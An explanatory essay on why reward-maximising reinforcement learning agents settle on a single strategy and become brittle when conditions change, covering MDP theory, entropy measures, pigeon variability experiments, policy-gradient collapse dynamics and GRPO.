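# Why reward-maximising agents settle on narrow strategies, and when this makes them brittle

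## Agents, rewards and the different kinds of variability

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a program, called an agent. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many attempts changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have used it to train robots to walk and programs to play board games and video games, and the companies that build language models use it in the later stages of training.

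An agent trained to maximise reward often ends up with one way of doing its task, such as a single route, gait or style of proof, even where several would work. This usually doesn't matter, but if that way stops working, an agent that has lost its alternatives may keep doing what used to earn reward. It is hard to tell how much of trained agents' brittleness comes from this narrowing and how much has other causes, partly because people use words like "diverse" and "random" for several different properties.

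### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by six components. The first two are a set of states and a set of actions. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking that action there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The sixth component is a distribution over starting states for each episode (one complete attempt at the task). "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything that matters for what happens next. For example, if it matters whether the agent has already seen a closed road, the state must include that information.

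A policy, written π(a | s), is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of choosing action a in state s, and it is deterministic if in every state it puts all the probability on one action. The return of an episode is the sum of its discounted rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and training searches for the policy with the highest return on average.

Variety appears nowhere in that objective. To talk about it one needs a measure of spread, and the standard one is entropy. For the actions available in state s it is

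H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) ln π(a | s).

Entropy is zero when one action is certain. With n actions, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, at ln n. A fair coin toss between two actions has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69, or 1 bit using a base-2 logarithm.

A related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a | s) ln [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)].

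The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they agree. People who train language models use it to keep the model close to a reference model, which is the model as it was before reward training began. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the reference chooses between two routes with equal probability and the trained policy always takes the first. The divergence of the trained policy from the reference is only ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the trained policy has abandoned the second route entirely. The divergence of the reference from the trained policy is infinite, because the reference takes the second route half the time and the trained policy gives that route zero probability.

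If the reference spreads its probability evenly over n actions, the KL divergence from it equals ln n − H, so penalising the divergence rewards entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, point out that the ln n term still matters when some states offer more actions than others. Rewarding entropy alone draws an agent towards states with many options, and penalising the KL divergence instead removes that attraction.

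The last term is environment shift, which means that an agent trains under one set of conditions and then has to work under another. Kumar and colleagues express this as a second MDP with the same states and actions but a different transition rule or reward function. In their experiments with simulated robots, the change was an obstacle in the way, a force pushing on a joint, or the failure of some motors. New opponents and partners also count as a shift, because for the agent their behaviour is part of the transition rule. A policy is brittle if it loses a large part of its return after a shift under which some available strategy would still have done well. If every route to the goal is blocked, an agent that fails to reach it is not brittle in this sense, because a greater variety of strategies would not have helped.

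### Two routes to one goal

Kumar and colleagues introduce their work with the example of walking through a forest. A conventionally trained agent may memorise the shortest path, whereas a person who has wandered a little remembers other paths, including some slightly longer ones, and can use them when the shortest is closed. A smaller version of this example, with numbers, is enough to distinguish most of the ideas that get confused.

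An agent can take either of two routes to a goal. Route A takes 10 steps and route B takes 11. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting, so the return on route A is −10. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains with both routes open. Then a tree falls across route A, and the agent can discover this only after walking 4 steps along it. Here is how four agents perform before the tree falls and over the ten episodes afterwards.

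| Agent | Cost per episode in training | Total cost of ten episodes after the block |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | 10 | 1,000 |
| Tosses a coin between A and B each episode | 10.5 on average | 555 on average |
| Has a repertoire: tries A once, then keeps to B | 10 | 199 |
| Has a contingent plan: turns back at the block each time and takes B | 10 | 190 |

The first agent walks to the tree and pushes against it until the episode runs out, in all ten episodes. The second does the same in about half of its episodes and incurs a penalty of 11 in each of the others. Its total penalty can be far from the average, ranging from 110 if the coin lands on B every time to 1,000 if it lands on A every time. The second agent chooses between strategies at random and does not respond to what happens, so even after nine failures on A it is still equally likely to choose A or B.

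The third agent has a repertoire, a set of distinct strategies it can carry out and choose among. It spends one full episode stuck at the tree (100 steps), drops A, and takes 11 steps in each of the remaining nine. It can switch because it knows B and keeps a record between episodes. The fourth agent has a contingent plan, which specifies what to do if the first attempt fails. In each episode it walks 4 steps out, meets the tree, walks 4 steps back and takes the 11 steps of B, for a total of 19. It has no randomness and no memory between episodes, so it rediscovers the tree every time. The ranking of the last two rows therefore depends on the horizon, and from the twelfth episode on, the agent with the repertoire has the lower total. An agent that turned back at the tree once and remembered it would beat both, with a total of 118 steps over the ten episodes.

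None of the four agents illustrates action noise, which is randomness in single actions. A fifth agent might always take route A but make one step in ten backwards. In training it needs a little over 12 steps to arrive, so its penalty is larger than that of the agent that walks A without noise. After the tree falls, its penalty is 100 per episode, like the first agent's, because stepping backwards on route A never puts it on route B. Noise can help here only if it affects the choice at the fork, and then the agent is mixing strategies with unequal probabilities.

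The agent that always takes A and the agent with the contingent plan earn exactly the same reward at every step of training. They differ only in what they would do on meeting a fallen tree, a state that training never visits, so the training reward gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Whether an agent ends up with the plan depends on something else, perhaps how it generalises from other tasks or whether somebody occasionally blocked A during training. The coin-tosser is the only agent in the table whose variety an observer could see in training, and the only one that does worse there because of its variety, by half a step per trip. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how likely the block is.

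### Measuring variety

Researchers measure an agent's variability in at least three ways: the entropy of its actions, the number of states it visits, and the number of distinct strategies it succeeds with. On ordinary trips, with route A still open, the five agents score as follows.

| Agent | Action entropy per trip | States visited over many trips | Successful routes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | 0 bits | 11 | 1 |
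| Takes A, one step in ten backwards | about 5.8 bits | 11 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin between A and B | 1 bit | 21 | 2 |
| Has a repertoire | 0 bits | 11 | 1 |
| Has a contingent plan | 0 bits | 11 | 1 |

The stumbling agent has by far the highest entropy of the five because it adds a little randomness at every step, while the coin-tosser is random only once, at the fork. In the other two columns, the coin-tosser ranks above the stumbling agent. None of the columns distinguishes the two agents that cope best with the tree, because all three measures describe what an agent does. These two differ from the first agent in what they could do, which can be observed only by blocking the route.

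Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran a simulation in which the same disagreement shows up on a larger scale. The agents live on a grid divided into four rooms, with a small food source in a corner of each. An agent has nine possible moves, including standing still. It loses one unit of energy per time step, regains some at the food, and can move only while it has energy left. One agent picked uniformly among the available moves, which gave it the highest possible action entropy at every step, and it starved before it had explored much of the grid. Another maximised food, with an occasional random move. It spent most of its time near one food source and, on average, never covered the whole arena. A third agent, built to maximise the entropy of its future paths, did get into all four rooms, partly because it moved with little or no randomness when its energy ran low and it had to eat.

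Counting states also has a weakness, because the variety can come from the environment rather than from the agent's choices. In another version of the grid, one room was noisy, and an agent there jumped to a random neighbouring square whatever it did. Such an agent visits many squares without choosing any of them.

The remaining kind of variability, the number of distinct successful strategies, comes closest to what matters for brittleness but is the hardest to compute, because researchers have to decide when two strategies are different. This is easy for two routes through a forest, but for two proofs of the same theorem, or two ways for a six-legged robot to limp, it takes judgement, and researchers may disagree. Many studies of language models instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which avoids this judgement by counting only successes.

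### Pigeons that earned food by varying

Psychologists encountered these problems in animals decades earlier. One long-standing view is that reward narrows behaviour, and that any remaining variation is error or reflects the experimenter's ignorance of its causes. There is good evidence that reward narrows behaviour. In *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons* (1980), Barry Schwartz gave 12 pigeons two keys and fed them for any sequence of eight pecks with exactly four on each key. Seventy sequences qualified, but each bird developed one that dominated its behaviour. The sequences became much more variable once the food stopped. A recent experiment, reported by the University of Iowa in April 2026, found a milder narrowing. Six pigeons could peck five buttons in any order, and all 120 orders earned food. Every bird performed all 120, but each came to favour some over others.

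The evidence is against the second half of the old view. Many animals behave more variably in some circumstances than in others. Neuringer and Jensen (2012), in *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant*, give examples, including hares that zigzag unpredictably when a fox chases them and male zebra finches, whose song varies more when they are alone than when they sing to a female. Those habits evolved, but in an experiment published in 1985, Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer showed that reward can also change how variably an animal behaves within its own lifetime.

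Their pigeons also pecked a left and a right key eight times per trial, but did not have to peck each key four times, so 256 sequences were possible. In one condition, called Lag 50, a bird received food only if its sequence differed from each of the previous 50. Repeating one of those sequences led to a short timeout in the dark with the keys switched off. Under this rule, a bird that always pecked the same sequence would get almost no food, while one that pecked at random would be fed on about 82% of trials, because that is the chance of a random sequence differing from the previous 50. The birds' sequences became highly variable. In tests with shorter and longer lags, variability increased with the lag, up to a lag of about 25.

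Page and Neuringer tested whether the variability was just a by-product of missed food. Withholding food makes animals vary their behaviour anyway, as Schwartz had seen, and a lag rule withholds food whenever a bird repeats itself. They recorded which trials had ended in food under Lag 50, then replayed that schedule to the same bird regardless of what it pecked. Food was as intermittent as before but no longer depended on varying. Variability fell markedly, rose again when they restored Lag 50, and fell a second time when they returned to the replayed schedule. According to Neuringer, in *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* (2004), the easiest sequences, such as eight pecks on the left key or eight on the right, tended to take over when varying no longer mattered.

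The same pigeons' ability to switch between varying and repeating is, if anything, more telling. In a further experiment, Page and Neuringer fed birds for varying their sequences when the keys were lit in one colour and for repeating a single fixed sequence when they were lit in another. The birds learned to do both, and their behaviour switched accordingly when the experimenters swapped the colours. People can be even more selective. Neuringer and Jensen describe a study in which participants drew rectangles on a screen for points, without being told what earned them. One group learned to score by varying the position and shape of the rectangles while keeping the size about the same, though many participants could not identify the rule. This variation was probably not just error, since error would be expected to affect size as well.

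To measure all this the pigeon researchers used the U-value, which is entropy divided by its largest possible value:

U = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n,

where pᵢ is the share of trials on which sequence i occurred and n is the number of possible sequences. It is 0 if the animal only ever repeats one sequence and 1 if it uses all of them equally. Equal use does not imply unpredictability, though. A bird that pecked left, right, left, right for ever would score a perfect 1 on single pecks. Counted in overlapping pairs it would score 0.5, because left-left and right-right never occur, and this is why Page and Neuringer computed the figure for single pecks, pairs and triplets. Even then no one statistic can establish that behaviour is random, as Neuringer acknowledges. Lag 50 itself does not strictly call for randomness. A bird with a prodigious memory could cycle through 51 sequences in a fixed order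 and eat on every trial.

Researchers still dispute what the pigeons were learning. Neuringer holds that reward can act directly on variability, as it can on the force or speed of a peck, and that the birds draw on some internal source of randomness. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, accept that the effect is highly reliable but think a simpler mechanism may produce it. Under a lag rule, a sequence that has just earned food stops earning it for a while and weakens. Sequences the bird has not used lately are likely to earn food, and they gain strength when they do. Strengthening and weakening individual sequences in this way would keep the bird switching among them without it aiming for variety.

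In support, they cite ways in which variability differs from other learned responses. Learning is usually weaker when the wait between a response and its reward is longer. But in one experiment with four-peck sequences, pigeons met the variability rule on fewer than 32% of trials when they could peck freely and on roughly 75% when the apparatus forced a two-second pause after each peck. Neuringer's side replies that a pause helps the bird forget its last peck, which makes random behaviour easier, so this result doesn't show which account is right. Both accounts also fit the fall in variability under the replayed schedule. On both, the birds kept varying because a sequence rewarded on one trial would not be rewarded on the next. With routes A and B, by contrast, the ten-step route is better every time, as long as both stay open.

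## Why the best policy for a fixed reward can be a single fixed strategy

While both routes through the forest are open, an agent gains nothing by sometimes taking the longer one. The same holds for a very large class of tasks. Suppose a task is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the agent always sees the current state and maximises discounted return with γ below 1. Then there is a deterministic policy, depending only on the current state, whose expected return from every starting state is at least as high as that of any other policy, including policies that choose actions at random or use the full history. Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, calls this the fundamental theorem of MDPs.

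### The argument from the Bellman equation

Write v\*(s) for the best expected return that policies can reach from state s. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

v\*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v\*(s′)].

The bracket is the value of taking action a now and doing as well as possible afterwards.

To see why the equation holds, take any policy, however complicated. Its return from s is an average over its possible first actions, each contributing its immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state on. That later return can't exceed v\*(s′), and an average can't exceed the largest number being averaged, so no policy beats the right-hand side. An agent can also get arbitrarily close to the right-hand side by taking the action with the largest bracket and then following a nearly optimal policy from the next state.

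Suppose the agent always takes an action that maximises the bracketed expression, breaking ties by a fixed rule. If it does this for k steps and then collects v\* of the state it has reached, the expected discounted total is exactly v\*(s), by applying the equation k times. Everything after step k is multiplied by γᵏ, so that part approaches zero as k grows, and the policy by itself must earn v\*(s). The policy uses no randomness or memory, and by the definition of v\* no other policy earns more.

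Randomising between actions can't beat always taking the best one, because the expected return is then an average of the actions' returns. At the fork, a policy that takes route A with probability p has an expected return of −10p − 11(1 − p), or p − 11, which is highest at p = 1. The forest example has no discounting and a limit of 100 steps, but the same reasoning works backwards from the last step if the state includes the number of steps left. The assumption of finitely many actions also matters. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example with infinitely many actions, where action number a earns 1 − 1/a. There is no best action because each one earns less than the next.

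### The argument from geometry

The same result has a geometric proof, which makes it easier to see what happens when an assumption fails. For each state and action, count how often the agent takes that action there, giving later visits less weight:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The expected return is then Σ R(s, a) η(s, a), summed over all states and actions. The policy affects the return only through the visit counts η(s, a), and the return is linear in them.

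Not every table of counts is possible. The counts can't be negative, and the visits to a state have to match the arrivals there:

Σₐ η(s, a) = d₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) η(s′, a′),

where d₀(s) is the chance of starting in s. These conditions define a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it contains exactly the points that one can get by averaging the points of deterministic policies, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes a proof that the deterministic policies are its corners. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. It may reach it along a whole edge or face as well, but only if the function is level there.

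*The Fundamental Theorem* has a two-state example. In the starting state the agent can stay, for a reward of 1, or leave for a second state, for a reward of ½. Once there it collects ½ per step for ever. If it stays with probability p at each step, its return is

½ · p / (1 − γp) + ½ · 1 / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, always staying earns 10 and leaving at once earns 5. An agent that stays with probability 0.9 at each step earns only about 7.4, less than half of the possible gain over leaving at once, because it chooses again at every step and eventually leaves. If it instead tossed a fair coin once, at the start, to decide between always staying and leaving at once, it would earn 7.5 on average. The return curves steeply as a function of the probability of staying, p, but it is a straight line, 5 + x/2, as a function of x, the discounted number of times the agent stays. The maximum is therefore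 at the end of the line where the agent always stays.

### Margins and ties

The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy is deterministic, but others may be stochastic. People sometimes write as if every optimal policy were deterministic. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) states the classical result correctly, but a page later describes the optimal policy as "always deterministic and Markovian".

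*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes all the optimal policies for a fixed reward. Each state has a set of optimal actions, and a policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, it takes only actions from that set. It can divide its probability among those actions in any way.

If one strategy is better than another by a margin Δ, a policy that chooses the worse one with probability ε loses εΔ in expected reward. In the forest example, route B is one step longer, so taking it on one trip in ten adds a tenth of a step to the average trip. Any use of B lowers the expected reward, so the optimal policy never takes it, even if B is only a centimetre longer.

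If both routes take 10 steps, the agent earns −10 however it divides its choices between them, so the objective doesn't favour using one route over using both. *The Fundamental Theorem* calls such ties "extremely common", since duplicating an action is enough to create one. Maximising return therefore doesn't require an agent to drop one of two equally good routes, and if it does drop one, the explanation has to come from how training works.

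A deterministic policy specifies an action for every state, including those the agent never meets, so it is more than a single path. The agent that turns back at the fallen tree follows such a policy, and while both routes are open, its policy corresponds to the same corner of the polytope as always taking A. So the theorem alone doesn't imply that an optimal agent is brittle.

### When randomness or memory pays

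Each assumption behind the theorem excludes some situations in which a single fixed action per state is not enough.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* shows why full observation matters, using a task that amounts to two rooms that look alike. In one room, action A moves the agent to the other room and gives a reward of R, while action B keeps it there and gives −R. In the other room, the actions swap roles. With R = 1 and a discount factor γ = 0.9, an agent that can tell the rooms apart gets a return of 10. If it can't tell them apart and always takes the same action, it gets at best one reward of 1 and then −1 forever, for a return of −8. Choosing by a fair coin raises the expected return to 0. Alternating between A and B gives at least 8, because the agent makes at most one mistake, on the first step.

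Here, memory helps the agent more than randomness does. An agent that records its history can treat that history as its state, so the theorem applies again. Even without memory, randomness is useful only where the agent is unsure which state it is in. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that some optimal memoryless policy is deterministic wherever the observation identifies the state. At the forest fork, the agent is unsure of its state if a tree may have fallen out of sight. Ghosh and colleagues treat uncertainty about a new environment as the same kind of hidden information.

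The theorem also assumes that the environment doesn't adapt to the agent's policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that you always play rock will always play paper, but if you pick each move at random with equal probability, you will break even on average. The theorem holds again against an opponent with fixed habits. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, the best reply is to always play paper.

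In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman tested how well deterministic policies hold up against an opponent trained to beat them. Two players contested a ball on a 4-by-5 grid, and he trained four policies for a million steps each. He trained two with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and settles on the highest. He trained the other two with minimax-Q, a variant that optimises against the worst possible opponent and may choose randomly among actions. All four won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of games against their challengers, somewhat short of the even result that a fully trained policy should get. The Q-learning policies won none, because every deterministic attack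 in this game has a perfect defence and their challengers had found it.

Randomness doesn't always help in an environment that reacts to the agent, however, because a friendly environment can do more for an agent that is predictable. In *Modeling Friends and Foes*, Ortega and Legg (2018) simulated slot machines with two arms, one of which paid out in each round. One player chose by coin toss, and another pulled the first arm 500 times and then the second 500 times. A machine that ignored the player's strategy paid both players equally. For the machines that reacted, their formulas imply that the predictable player should win about 28% of rounds against a mildly hostile machine, 13% against a more hostile one and 72% with a friendly one, compared with 50% for the coin-tosser in every case.

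A different kind of exception arises when the goal is not a sum of rewards over visits. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, consider an agent whose task is to cover its surroundings evenly. It starts between two rooms, with just enough steps to go round each once. If it has no memory, its best strategy is to pick a room at random, with equal odds, whenever it is in the middle. Its visits are evenly spread over many episodes, but in half of those episodes it goes round the same room twice. An agent that remembers where it has been covers both rooms every time, without any randomness.

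Which agent is better depends on what "evenly" means. If the goal is the entropy of visits averaged over many episodes, the coin-tosser does as well as any agent with memory. If the goal is the entropy within each episode, Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal, although finding it is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Entropy is a curved function of the visit counts, so a point between two corners can score higher than either. The entropy bonuses and KL penalties that engineers add to rewards are curved in the same way.

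The last exception is a side constraint. Suppose route A crosses a protected meadow and the agent may use it on at most half of its trips on average. Always taking A breaks the rule and always taking B means 11 steps per trip, so the best policy takes A half the time, for an average of 10.5 steps. The constraint cuts through the polytope and creates a new corner halfway between two old ones.

Even so, constraints make only a limited amount of variety necessary. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a general result that, for MDPs that are certain to end and have W constraints, some optimal policy chooses randomly at the start among W + 1 deterministic policies. With one limit on meadow crossings, an agent therefore never needs to choose among more than two deterministic policies, even in a forest with fifty paths. Randomness can also lose its value if the limit must hold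 on every run instead of on average. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) shows that, for one class of such problems, a deterministic policy that tracks the remaining allowance does as well as a random one. An agent allowed five crossings in ten trips can cross on the first five and take B afterwards.

### Whether a richer reward would ask for variety

Narrowness can come from a crude reward. People who want an agent to keep several routes in working order usually have a reason, and if that reason can be built into the task, a reward that captures it can make using several routes optimal. Suppose a tree blocks route A in a fraction q of training episodes, independently each time. A plan that tries A and switches to B when A is blocked takes 19 steps with the tree there and 10 without it, or 10 + 9q on average. This beats always taking B, which takes 11 steps, if q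 is below 1/9. The optimal policy is then still deterministic, but it uses both routes. If blocks are more frequent, always taking B is optimal, so training with the disruption still produces a narrow agent, but one that relies on B.

A reward can also depend on variety if the state includes enough history. The rule that fed pigeons only for sequences different from their last 50 is an example.

A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express some requests for variety. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out that no such reward makes an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors the only optimum. A reward of zero for everything makes the mixture optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that no reward of this type can capture certain sets of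 acceptable behaviours. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) repeats one of their examples, which can be pictured as two forks in a path. The designer accepts left then right, or right then left, but not the same turn twice. If both acceptable policies are optimal, left and right are both optimal at each fork, so turning left twice is also optimal. Recording the first turn in the state removes the problem.

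Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that construct a suitable reward if one exists and correctly report when none does. Someone still has to tell the algorithms which behaviours are acceptable. The objection therefore relies on whoever specifies the reward to foresee which alternatives will matter and decide what each is worth.

Suppose a designer wants the agent to keep using both forest routes and adds a bonus for taking B. No fixed bonus makes a mixture of the two routes the unique best choice. With a bonus worth 0.99 steps, the best policy is always to take A, and with 1.01 it is always to take B. If the bonus is worth exactly one step, the routes tie, so using both is no better than always using one.

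A bonus that changes with use can do better than a fixed reward. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove that for some goals, such as maximising the entropy of visits, no fixed reward has the same solutions as the goal. They instead train in rounds and revise the reward each time. For the entropy goal, the reward for an action in a given state is higher the less the earlier policies have used it. Ordinary reward maximisation then finds the best policy for that round, and the visit counts, averaged over all rounds, approach the optimum. The guarantee applies to that average, so the agent has to keep the earlier policies and choose among them, since the final round's policy alone may be as narrow as any other.

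## How training favours one strategy among equally good ones

When a trained agent drops one of two equally good routes, it does so because of how training adjusts its policy. Part of that process is simple enough to write as an equation.

### Policy gradients, step by step

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly, a little at a time, in whatever direction raises the expected reward. In the simplest case the agent chooses once among a few options. It keeps a score zᵢ for each, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

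pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Only differences between scores matter, since log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ.

In each round the agent picks an option i at random according to these probabilities, receives the reward rᵢ, and changes every score by

Δzₖ = η rᵢ (1[k = i] − pₖ).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and 1[k = i] equals 1 for the option the agent picked and 0 for the rest. A positive reward raises the score of the picked option and lowers the other scores.

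The average change in zᵢ follows from counting how often each thing happens. With probability pᵢ the agent picks option i, which adds rᵢ(1 − pᵢ). With probability pₖ it picks some other option k, which subtracts rₖpᵢ. Leaving out η, the total is

pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σₖ pₖrₖ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = pᵢaᵢ,

where r̄ is the average reward under the current policy and aᵢ, called the advantage, is how far option i beats that average. This is the exact gradient of the expected reward. If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, the log-ratio of two options changes at the rate

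d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive this equation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, treating each complete outcome of an episode as one option. They conclude that maximising expected reward inevitably concentrates a policy on a few outcomes. As a remedy, they propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its probability.

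An agent adjusts the score of a common option more often than that of a rare one. If options i and j earn the same reward, they have the same advantage a, and the gap between their scores changes in proportion to a(pᵢ − pⱼ), where pᵢ and pⱼ are the probabilities of choosing them. When a is positive, the likelier option's lead grows, even though both options earn the same reward.

### A worked case

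Suppose routes A and B both reach the goal, for a reward of 1, and route C ends in a swamp, for a reward of 0. The agent starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. Each route's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which gives 0.1, 0.06 and −0.16. The log-ratio of A to B therefore initially grows at a rate of 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04. As the agent learns to avoid the swamp, A gains more than its proportional share of the probability that C loses.

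The ordinary gradient favours the more likely of two tied options only while both are better than average. If C led to a better goal worth 2, the average reward would be 1.2, and A and B would both have an advantage of −0.2. The agent would then unlearn A faster than B, and the log-ratio would shrink at a rate of 0.04.

The result also depends on how the method measures the size of a step. The ordinary gradient measures it by the change in the scores, while the natural gradient uses the KL divergence to measure how far the probabilities move. For a softmax policy, the natural gradient gives a simpler rule. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) writes it as adding ηrᵢ to every score. Without the factor pᵢ, the scores of A and B rise by equal amounts, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 5 to 3. As C disappears, the policy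 approaches (0.625, 0.375, 0).

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result by a different method in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. They derive the update that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model's current distribution. That update multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor, so the proportions among correct answers don't change.

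The ordinary and natural gradients both maximise the same objective and eliminate C, but only the ordinary gradient widens the gap between A and B. The widening therefore can't come from the expected-reward objective alone, although Sinha and colleagues describe the collapse as independent of the optimisation algorithm. The natural gradient preserves the starting ratio of A to B, so an agent that started at 99 to 1 would stay there.

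### Whether collapse is inevitable and exponential

The equation in Sinha and colleagues' paper, as they state it, does not imply their further claims that the ratio between the leading outcome and any other grows exponentially and that collapse happens even when the rewards are equal.

If every option earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the exact gradient is also zero and the policy doesn't change, even if it strongly favours one option. The more likely of two equally good options can gain probability only if the agent still sometimes chooses a worse one.

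Even then, the drift weakens as the worse option disappears. In the worked case, the advantage of A and B equals c, the remaining probability of C. The log-ratio of A to B grows at the rate c(p_A − p_B). Once A dominates, c falls at a rate of about 2c², so after training for time t it is roughly 1/(2t). The log-ratio then also grows at about 1/(2t). Integrating this rate over time gives ½ ln t, so the ratio of A to B grows as the square root of t.

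The equations for this example have an exact solution, which gives the values below. Training time here means the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate.

| Training time | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.057 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.006 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.075 | 0.0006 | 12.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.026 | 0.00005 | 37.9 |
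| 1,000,000 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.0000005 | 377 |

The ratio is only 4.5 at time 100, but it would have reached about 91 if the log-ratio had kept growing at its initial rate of 0.04. Between the last two rows, training time increases a hundredfold and the ratio increases tenfold, which matches the square-root rule.

The ordinary gradient doesn't produce exponential growth when rewards are unequal, either. Mei and colleagues show that, when one option is strictly best, following the exact gradient shrinks the gap to the best reward only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The best option's advantage shrinks as the policy improves, which slows the updates. The natural gradient does converge exponentially, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally good options.

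The worked case supports a weaker claim. A eventually takes all the probability, and nothing in the expected reward ever raises B's probability again, but this takes a lot of training. When the agent succeeds on 99.9% of its trips, it still takes B on nearly one trip in ten, so an engineer who stops training at that point has an agent that uses both routes.

An experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows a much more abrupt collapse. An agent on a grid could reach two destinations worth the same reward, one by 35 different paths and the other by 7. It found both early in training but ended up going almost every time to the one with 35 paths. However, the agent chose one move at a time rather than a destination, learned from random samples, and received an entropy bonus, which by itself favours a destination with more paths to it. The result is good evidence that an agent can stop pursuing the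 less accessible outcome even when the rewards are equal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the expected-reward objective.

### What sampling adds

In practice, an agent has to estimate the gradient from its own attempts, and the estimate can change a policy that the exact gradient would leave unchanged.

Suppose A and B are the only routes and both earn 1. Training reinforces whichever route the agent happens to take. If the agent picks them equally often, each trip along A raises the log-ratio of A to B by η, and each trip along B lowers it by η. If A has reached a probability of 0.9, each trip along A raises the log-ratio by 0.2η and each trip along B lowers it by 1.8η, but the agent takes A nine times as often. The average change is zero in both cases, so the log-ratio wanders without a preferred direction. The wandering slows as the policy becomes more lopsided, so the agent spends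 most of its time near one extreme or the other.

Huang and colleagues analyse the equivalent process in language models, where a model repeatedly trains on its own samples and every sample counts as a success. They prove that, although the average update is zero, the expected entropy falls at every step if entropy is a concave function along the path of each update. An unusual sample can still raise the entropy temporarily.

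They then gave every sample a reward of −1. The theorem predicts that this will narrow the policy rather than spread it out, even though it mostly penalises common answers. In their experiment the entropy did fall, through rare but sharp drops. The two routes show why. When A has probability 0.9, about nine trips in ten take A, and each now lowers the log-ratio by 0.2η, but a single trip along B raises it by 1.8η.

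The usual way to reduce this noise is to subtract a baseline b from the reward before each update. This can change individual updates a great deal, but the average update stays the same because the bracket 1[k = i] − pₖ averages to zero. If both routes are worth 1 and the baseline is 1, every update is zero and the wandering stops.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a method for training language models that takes its baseline from the samples themselves. The model answers the same question K times, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The advantage of answer i is

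Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + a small constant).

Suppose eight answers out of ten are correct. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one −2. If five of the correct answers use one method and three use another, the methods receive total pushes of 2.5 and 1.5. This is the same imbalance as between routes A and B. If all ten answers are correct, every advantage is zero and there is no update, as Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out. A model that always answers correctly therefore stops drifting, whatever mixture of methods it has by then. (GRPO also limits how far a single update can move a probability, which doesn't affect this point.)

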